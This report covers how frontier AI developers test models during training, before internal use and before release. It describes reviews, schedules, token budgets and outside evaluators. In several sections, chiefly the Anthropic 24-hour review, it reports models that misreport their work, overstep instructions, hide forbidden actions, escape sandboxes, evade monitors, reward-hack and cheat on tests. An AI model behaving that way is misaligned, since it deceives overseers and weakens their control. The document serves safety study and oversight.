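No team can investigate every score at every checkpoint, so developers choose a few leading indicators and plot them during training. A useful dashboard shows each indicator next to its forecast, its alert threshold and the results of earlier models at the same stage.

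Dashboards easily produce too many alarms. Suppose a team tracks 40 indicators, each with a 2.5% chance of going off by accident at any checkpoint. The team will get an average of one false alarm per checkpoint, and staff will soon start ignoring them. Requiring an indicator to go off at two checkpoints in a row cuts this to about one false alarm every 40 checkpoints, if the errors are independent. This delays real alarms by one checkpoint, which is a short time if the developer tests often.

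OpenAI has proposed that developers across the industry use one of these indicators, perplexity, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post the company published on November 30. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has released figures on how its perplexity scores changed over time, but it has not specified the first threshold.

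Companies would need to convert perplexity to a common unit, such as bits per byte, before comparing it, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits per token. That comes to 750 bits for the passage, or 0.75 bits per byte. Another model splits the same passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, or 3.32 bits per token, which comes to 0.66 bits per byte. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity. Companies would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity captures little of what reinforcement learning adds, so a threshold based on it alone would miss a growing share of progress.

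Indicators of behaviour matter as well. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic automatically screened a significant fraction of the reinforcement learning transcripts and regularly ran behavioural audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke misbehaviour. The screening found some reward hacking, in which the model earned high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks. This raised some concern, but Anthropic could not tell how it would affect real use. The capability indicators were easier to act on. They suggested the model was so capable that Anthropic added a new review before letting staff use it.

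### Which checkpoints developers test

The results in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview come from the final version with safeguards in place, unless otherwise noted. The biology and chemistry tests were an exception. Anthropic ran the automated ones on several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

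Taking the highest score tends to overestimate capability. If five checkpoints are equally good, the best of their five scores on a 200-question test will be about four points too high on average. For a safety decision, overestimating is the safer error, and it partly makes up for weak elicitation. But it distorts comparisons between models if the developer tested more checkpoints of one than of the other.

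Studies with human participants take too long to start only once the final version is ready. Anthropic therefore ran its uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. It chose that checkpoint using automated tests and its staff's knowledge of how the versions differed. Based on automated scores, it was then confident that the checkpoint's risk-relevant abilities were comparable to the released model's.

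This is the nearby-checkpoint method that the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider reliable. Anthropic runs uplift trials because automated tests can't capture everything that matters about helping a person, yet it relies on automated tests to confirm that nothing important changed after the trial. The approach is still better than skipping the trial, and probably better than rushing it at the end. A developer could occasionally check the approach by repeating a small part of the trial on the final model.

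Anthropic bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend during training. The trend is useful because a skill that is still improving quickly at the last checkpoint may improve further with a modest update. Even so, Anthropic discovered late in the process that oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

Testing checkpoints also gives a developer an earlier version of the model to return to if a problem appears. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic proposed auditing models for signs of misalignment during fine-tuning. If an audit found any, the developer would look quickly for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, it would change its plans. Retrying makes it more likely that some model passes, but it doesn't make a pass more trustworthy. Suppose half of all attempts produce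 a misaligned model, and the audit misses one in ten of those but passes every aligned model. Then about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned (0.05 out of 0.55), however many times the developer retries. If the developer also trains against whatever the audit flags, the audit may start missing more misaligned models.

### Why testing has moved earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that an unreleased model could already do harm, although public release had looked like the main danger when developers began publishing safety frameworks. It called for earlier tests for dangerous capabilities, better forecasts before training and stronger security throughout development.

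In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Capability evaluations can themselves be dangerous, so a developer needs some evidence about a model's behaviour and its containment before running the riskiest tests.

Models have also become more persistent. During internal use at OpenAI, a long-running model worked for an hour until it found a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would have missed this. OpenAI also concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody approved. It moved towards monitoring whole sessions.

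Early testing places a burden on developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that containing more autonomous models may require substantial computing resources, tighter control of infrastructure and slower training cycles. A company that accepts these burdens alone gives its competitors an advantage.

Regulation doesn't fully solve this, because most of it concerns models that outsiders use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined American and European rules as of 2025 and found that unclear scope could let internal systems escape them. Companies' own compliance documents can have similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's law and the EU AI Act, applies its risk assessments to external deployments. It applies them to internal deployments only in some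 cases, and then only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as the evaluations run during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could then work as agents inside the company's systems, sometimes without asking permission for each action. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review. Until the review ended, only a small testing group could use the model, and agentic tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were off limits.

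A team of specialists from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran a smaller version of the usual behavioural audit, checked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and measured how well the model could reason without writing anything down. They also replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

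The team also repeated the audit after suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. This was a sensible precaution, because Anthropic later found evidence that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

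Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down every similar job on the server, despite warnings to be careful. Another version published internal code against the user's wishes. In a few cases the model did something it appeared to know was forbidden and tried to hide it. Anthropic concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks and was not pursuing a goal of its own. It acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, and that it had not understood the level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

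Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. The automated auditor struggles to fake very long sessions convincingly, and the trouble arose in long sessions. A small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. The short deadline also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. In a retrospective, Anthropic decided it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint to fix any problems.

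The worst behaviours were also so rare that even perfect test scenarios could have missed them. Attempts at concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, or one in 100,000. Testers need about 3/r interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of behaviour that occurs at rate r, so a rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 interactions. They would also have to recognise the example when it appeared.

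Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated its decision-making. But Anthropic said the model posed added risk because of its greater abilities and the new kinds of work they made possible. An alignment evaluation that compares two models on identical tasks can't detect this added risk, because staff will give the stronger model harder tasks and wider access.

A day of testing was still worthwhile, since it could have caught a blatant problem. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software that staff use. The more important lesson is probably that internal use is a stage of testing, so a developer should expand it gradually and monitor it closely.

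### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra that had to be completed before staff could start using the model. It also tightened isolation, encrypted checkpoints and began monitoring every session in full, including the model's written reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

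That is a much larger sample than a small group of testers could produce in a day, but behaviour rarer than about one in 18,000 tasks could still easily fail to appear. Like Anthropic's week of prompts, replays also start from situations that arose when people were using an older model, so they leave out any work that staff would trust only the new model to do.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines place a review much earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. Ideally, the team would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

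卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes what the document has to cover. The training team must explain how it has reduced the chance that training produces bad behaviour, for instance by finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating. It must also show that the sandbox and the infrastructure around it are secure, and that monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour. A colleague from outside the team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond.

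Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

The automatic pause may be the most useful of these rules. Most reviews depend on a busy person deciding to stop something expensive, but here training stops unless someone acts. This only works if the alerts are accurate, since a team that receives dozens of false ones will learn to acknowledge them without looking. The vetoes are harder to assess because all the reviewers work for the company whose schedule they would be delaying. However, OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the documents.

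OpenAI uses strict containment during research in addition to the stage reviews it described in November. 日本時事新聞 reported that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

A developer needs both a safety case and a review before staff use, because the safety case has to rely on predictions about how a training run will go, while the review can use tests of the actual model. Every required check also adds waiting time, and OpenAI had already paused some training in 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards.

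### The gap between internal use and release

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company published the system card, which described the model's abilities and the incidents, 42 days later, on April 7. Anthropic also published its first Risk Report on February 24, but the most capable model it discussed was Opus 4.6, so the report was already out of date. The rules may have allowed Anthropic to omit Mythos Preview, since they left the scope for internal models largely to the company's judgement.

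The gap did not close in April, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Brinton used METR's data in *If it's not safe for the public* to compare the best model available to most Anthropic staff with the best one available to the public, day by day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when the company withdrew its Fable model. Five points is about 4.4 months of progress on the old trend of 13.6 points a year, or about 2.3 months at METR's estimate of the recent pace, which is 1.9 times as fast.

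A gap of this size weakens any safety measure that applies only to public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, opposes withholding models from the public unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, it argues, the company still benefits from the model in its own research while outsiders know less about what the model can do. But there was a good reason to withhold Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Releasing it to everyone would have given attackers that ability before defenders could repair the flaws. Publishing more about internal models, or giving embedded outside assessors access to them, would narrow the information gap without that danger.

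### A fixed wait before internal use

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a simple rule. Before anyone uses a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer files its hash with an auditor and waits a set number of days. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version the developer tested. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents take longer to show up.

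The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, subject to later confirmation.

Training could continue during the wait. If the rule blocked training too, annawang argues, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Algorithms would also improve in the meantime, and developers could then apply all the improvements at once.

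A fixed period has a clear advantage over Anthropic's 24 hours because an impatient team cannot shorten it. It also gives testers time for rehearsals, long sessions and second opinions. If Anthropic had filed a hash for Mythos Preview on February 23, a 10-day wait would have ended on March 5, and a 90-day wait on May 24, nearly seven weeks after the system card came out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed something similar. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. His main aim is to slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

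Gould and Bostock tested this proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. If time horizons double every 110 days, a 60-day wait leaves staff with a model whose horizon is about a third shorter than that of the newest model. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. These figures depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but if they are roughly right, they suggest that a wait would give developers time for testing while slowing AI progress fairly little.

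The most serious problem with the rule is that it would harm safety. Anthropic found the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview through monitored staff use, which the rule would postpone, and then adjusted the training several times. Any change to the weights produces a new hash and starts a new wait, so staff would keep using the flawed version until the wait for the improved one ended. The emergency exception wouldn't cover ordinary improvements. Allowing small changes without a new wait would help, but somebody would have to decide which changes count as small.

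Developers could also game the rule. A company might claim that a new model is not substantially more capable than the last, and choose nearly saturated benchmarks to support this. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption, but has not settled on a penalty. A company might also invite hundreds of engineers to "test" the model on their normal work, or put real research problems into the training tasks, since continuing to train a model doesn't count as using it. An auditor who holds only a hash would need access to the company's logs to notice any of this.

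A company could also technically comply with the rule by filing the hash, running a few quick tests and waiting out the required period. annawang notes that a wait could depend on a condition instead of a date. One option would be to require a set number of monitored tasks, widening access in steps as the total grows. This would work better than a fixed period for catching rare behaviour, because the chance of seeing it depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of days. However, a developer in a hurry could fill the quota with easy tasks.

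elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, weigh delays against a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on improving capabilities. They find caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay has more effect in the long run. A cap does nothing to ensure that a particular model gets tested, however, so it is a substitute only if the goal is to slow progress.

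Brinton would go further and allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. This would close the gap in access between staff and the public, and outsiders would see what was driving a company's progress. But public release and internal use carry different risks. A model can be too dangerous to give to criminals and still be safe for monitored use by a small research team. The rule would also give companies a strong reason to release their best models too soon, because they couldn't use them internally until they did.

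## Testing the release candidate in the time available

By the time a developer picks a release candidate, it may have weeks of results from earlier checkpoints and from its staff's use of the model. The developer still has to test the candidate, because the last rounds of post-training may have changed what the model can do, and the model is about to go to people the developer can't supervise. The schedule is often tightest at this point, with a launch date set and competitors close behind.

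### From candidate to decision

Testers start with automated benchmarks, after confirming that they have the right weights and that their tools work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may run only part of a large benchmark at first, then the rest if the model scores close to a level of concern.

Elicitation begins once there are failures to study. Staff fix bad prompts and broken tools, note any weaknesses that a determined adversary could sometimes get around, and rerun the tests.

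Meanwhile, specialists test the model by hand. A virologist may notice that an answer is nearly right and ask a follow-up question that gets the model to complete it, which a fixed list of questions can't do.

The team then analyses the results and writes a report. A useful report gives margins of error and explains why the model's performance does or doesn't remove an obstacle for an attacker. Experts who did not run the tests check the reasoning. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decides.

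A relative capability assessment is often enough for a model below the frontier or slightly better than its predecessor, and the Frontier Model Forum says it takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the candidate, and longer if the first results look worrying. These figures date from April 2025, and agent tests have become much longer since.

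Studies with human participants don't fit into either period. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task using ordinary online resources, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% among novices who also have the model. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise to 30%, it needs about 290 in each. The developer has to recruit these people, train them in laboratory safety and supervise them, possibly for weeks. It also can't easily use them again, because someone who has done the task is no longer a novice.

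The Frontier Model Forum suggests applying the results of an occasional study to similar models, which is reasonable while models improve slowly. When they improve quickly, newer models have already surpassed the one studied, as happened with Anthropic's long biology trial.

### A ten-day schedule

Suppose a team has ten working days to run a bottleneck assessment. The durations below are illustrative, but the order mostly follows from what each step needs.

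| Working days | Step | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check weights, tools and access | The release candidate |
| 2–3 | First automated runs | Working tools |
| 2–7 | Manual testing by specialists | Working tools |
| 4–5 | Elicitation | Failures from the first runs |
| 6–7 | Final automated runs | The best prompts and settings |
| 8 | Analysis and draft report | All the test results |
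| 9 | Expert review | The draft report |
| 10 | Corrections and decision | The reviewers' comments |

Manual testing can run alongside the automated work. The other seven steps must be done in order, so hiring more people does little to shorten them. Testers can't improve their prompts until they have seen the old ones fail, and reviewers can't check an argument until someone has written it. Extra computers speed up a benchmark made of many short tasks, but they don't shorten a single attempt at a 20-hour task.

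This schedule has no slack. If each of the seven chained steps has a 10% chance of overrunning by a day, the team has a 48% chance of finishing on time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some flexibility for unexpected findings and expert consultation. Without that flexibility, the team will probably cut the review first, because it comes near the end and skipping it leaves no obvious gap in the results.

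Suppose a new checkpoint arrives on the morning of day six, perhaps because the post-training team has stopped the model from refusing harmless requests. Restarting the tests would move the decision from day 10 to day 15. If the company keeps the original date, testers have two days to test the new checkpoint before they must begin the analysis.

The change of checkpoint affects the automated tests least, because their final runs had not started. The team can run them on the new checkpoint with the settings it found for the old one, though those settings may no longer be the best and there is no time to check. Manual testing is affected much more, because the specialists have spent four of their six days on a version the company won't release. They should probably use the remaining two days to repeat the attempts that came closest to succeeding, since a small change in the model could make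 one of them succeed.

The team could also run the same automated tests on both checkpoints and keep the earlier manual findings if the scores match, though matching scores are weak evidence unless the test is large. At scores near 50%, the team needs at least 2,200 questions per checkpoint to reliably distinguish a three-point change from chance, or somewhat fewer if both checkpoints answer the same questions. A simpler protection is a cut-off date, after which any new checkpoint automatically delays the release.

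Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research also comes to ten working days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short as a way of slowing AI progress. The wait gives testers two weeks in which they aren't competing with capability researchers for the model, but the promise, as Häggström quotes it, doesn't require any tests during that time or specify whether a late checkpoint, like the one on day six, restarts the wait.

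### The dispute over OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news summary which says that staff and outside groups had recently been getting just days to assess new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while o3 had days.

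One person told a newspaper that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. The article also cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team ran the tests. Testing that starts after the invitations go out can still lead to better safeguards, but it is unlikely to delay the launch.

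The sources also complained that OpenAI had run some tests on checkpoints that it then continued to develop, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. That may well have been true, but the reply depends on OpenAI's own judgement of which changes matter.

The other complaint was that OpenAI had not run tests it had promised. It had said it would use custom datasets and fine-tuning to check its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. Faster computers would not resolve this complaint, which is about whether the company ran the test at all.

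Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI credited automation for the time saved. When it published its updated framework four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI said that more frequent model updates required more frequent testing. It said it was building a larger set of automated evaluations and would continue expert "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

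Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the loss, since GPT-4's testers had to invent many tests that later teams could reuse. But reuse helps only with dangers that somebody has already thought of. If it takes two months of probing to discover an unexpected ability, a team with one week will probably miss it, however quickly its benchmarks run. Deep dives could find such abilities if they were long enough, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how long they would last or how often they would happen.

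### How much compute a test allows

Deadlines also affect how long testers let a model work on each task. Most agent tests limit the tokens a model can use per attempt. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because agents tended to get stuck early and extra tokens mostly didn't help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since found that a limit can cause tests to miss much of what a model can do.

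In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their own private hacking tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. To keep long attempts going, AISI used compaction, in which the model replaces the older parts of its working record with a summary.

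The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Their success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens. The newer models gained more from large budgets than the older ones.

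*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model could submit up to 999 answers and was told whether each was correct. The researchers then measured how much scores improved when the budget exceeded the largest that testers typically use.

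| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

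The small gains have different explanations. The TerminalBench budget rose by less than half, so the models had little opportunity to improve, and all six were still getting better when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, scores barely rose even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems, and gains varied a lot between models.

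Telling models whether they were right also increased the gain, from 8.3 to 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but much too generous for most of biology, where a novice may not learn that a procedure was wrong until an experiment fails.

AISI's time-horizon figures matter most for safety thresholds. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledged understated their ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the limit to 50 million.

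The estimated doubling time for horizons also fell, from 67–91 days under the small limit to 40–50 days under the large one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Going from a 2-hour horizon to a 14-hour one takes about 2.8 doublings, so a team that kept using the small limit would measure a 14-hour horizon six to eight months after the models had reached it. A sevenfold error would also exceed most of the safety buffers in the earlier examples.

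A token limit causes this kind of error because the compute an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones a safety team cares about. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model.

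Other researchers have found limits to these gains. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that the benefit of longer runs leveled off. Making several attempts in parallel helped less than expected, because the models were poor at picking out their correct answers. The study excluded methods that compress the agent's record, such as the compaction AISI relied on, and this may explain part of the difference in results. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets improved results on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, but not meaningfully on a test of defensive security work. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes.

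Money is a fairly small obstacle for a large developer. AISI's attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its hacking suite would cost about $3,550. Time is a larger obstacle. If one attempt at a long task takes 30 hours, three rounds of elicitation, each using the results of the one before, take almost four continuous days, and the ten-day schedule allowed only two days.

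### Tests that are too easy, and models that cheat

A larger budget reveals nothing more once a model can solve every task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored near 100% and were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber tests. A Cisco executive pointed out to Axios that a near-perfect score may also mean the developer trained the model on the test.

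Building a harder test takes time and can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. His company would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Each flaw would become less useful once somebody published a fix, because the fix could end up in the next model's training data. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it could expose systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

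Models also cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. At that rate, a team making 355 attempts at hacking tasks would need to find about 28 invalid results. Software can flag suspicious transcripts, but a person has to read them and decide whether the model broke the rules or found a clever solution. The team should also decide in advance how to count cheating, since that choice can change the result greatly, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

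More time helps staff detect cheating because they can read more transcripts. It helps less when a model recognises that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave outside the test. The model might hide a skill in a capability evaluation or behave better than usual in an alignment evaluation.

### Ways to save time

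Much of the work in a ten-day schedule can happen before day one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends arranging computing power and model access for testers in advance, and some developers keep outside specialists available. Rehearsing on an earlier checkpoint saves more time. Testers would still need to check that their prompts work on the final version, but elicitation might take one day instead of two. A late checkpoint would also disrupt the schedule less.

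Some developers preregister their evaluations, writing down their questions, scoring rules and statistical methods before they begin. This makes it harder for a team under pressure to explain away a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in a test only when they run it, so a rigid plan can commit them to a bad method. Developers could avoid most of that problem by allowing changes and recording the reason for each.

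Reusing earlier evidence can save whole steps, particularly for small updates, but a developer still needs a standard set of tests to check whether the evidence applies. Anthropic ran its usual safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 and compared the results with those for Mythos 5. In conversations, the new model did about as well as the old one, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic would have missed this if it had assumed the update was at least as safe as its predecessor.

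Testers can also stop a test early once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies. It ends the test when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, but requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method cut an evaluation of 200 questions, each repeated ten times, from 2,000 trials to between 60 and 860, a reduction of 57% to 97%. AISI found that the score estimates remained reliable.

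Agent tests usually have fewer repeats, so the method would probably save less on them. A team with enough computers to run every trial at once might not finish sooner, because the software needs some results before it can cancel the rest. The method is most useful when computing power is scarce. AISI suggests first running the whole test as normal while the software reports what it would have skipped.

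One long run can replace several shorter ones. *Beyond Success Rate* calculates from completed runs what each model would have scored if it had run out of money earlier. A developer can do the same with tokens and plot score against token budget from a single set of runs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the report should say so. AISI is trying to predict performance at high budgets from lower-budget runs but has not settled how reliable such predictions are.

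Irregular suggests choosing a budget using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets because very short attempts almost always fail. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Setting the budget near the lowest point is sensible for routine comparisons, but it could underestimate the danger from an attacker with one valuable target, who may be willing to pay far more per success.

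If testing can't finish in time, a developer can release the model in stages, perhaps starting with trusted partners or with low limits on how much each customer can use. Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, doesn't have those safeguards. A staged release gives testers more time before criminals get full access. It does little to reduce the risk that a model will cause harm on its own, because trusted partners may give it access to important systems.

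A developer can also install safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible test result and finish the detailed assessment during a limited release. Anthropic took a similar precaution in 2025, applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether the model needed them. This approach takes the slowest tests out of the launch schedule, but customers bear much of the burden, because safeguards designed for a more dangerous model will block some legitimate work. It also works only if the developer has estimated the worst case correctly, and an estimate based on tests with a budget of 2.5 million tokens may be far too low.

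## Time and access for outside evaluators

A developer's own testers can read the training logs and argue for more time. Outside evaluators work with whatever the developer gives them, often in the same busy days before a launch. They include government bodies, such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, and independent groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Their main advantage is that they don't lose revenue if the release is delayed. Government institutes can also use national security information that a company may not have.

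### Entering the schedule

Outside testing before a release usually starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, get secure access to an early checkpoint and apply their own methods. OpenAI must review and approve anything they publish, and it often summarises their findings in the system card. For GPT-5, outside groups tested hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks.

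Sometimes outsiders review the developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so assessors spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. Their feedback changed the final fine-tuning process, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. This kind of review uses outsiders' time efficiently, but they have to trust that the developer ran the experiment as described.

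Evaluators also need time to follow up on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are surprising, testers spend one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include studies with human participants. An evaluator with one week of access can run the automated tests but would have little or no time to investigate a worrying result.

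### How each limit weakens the results

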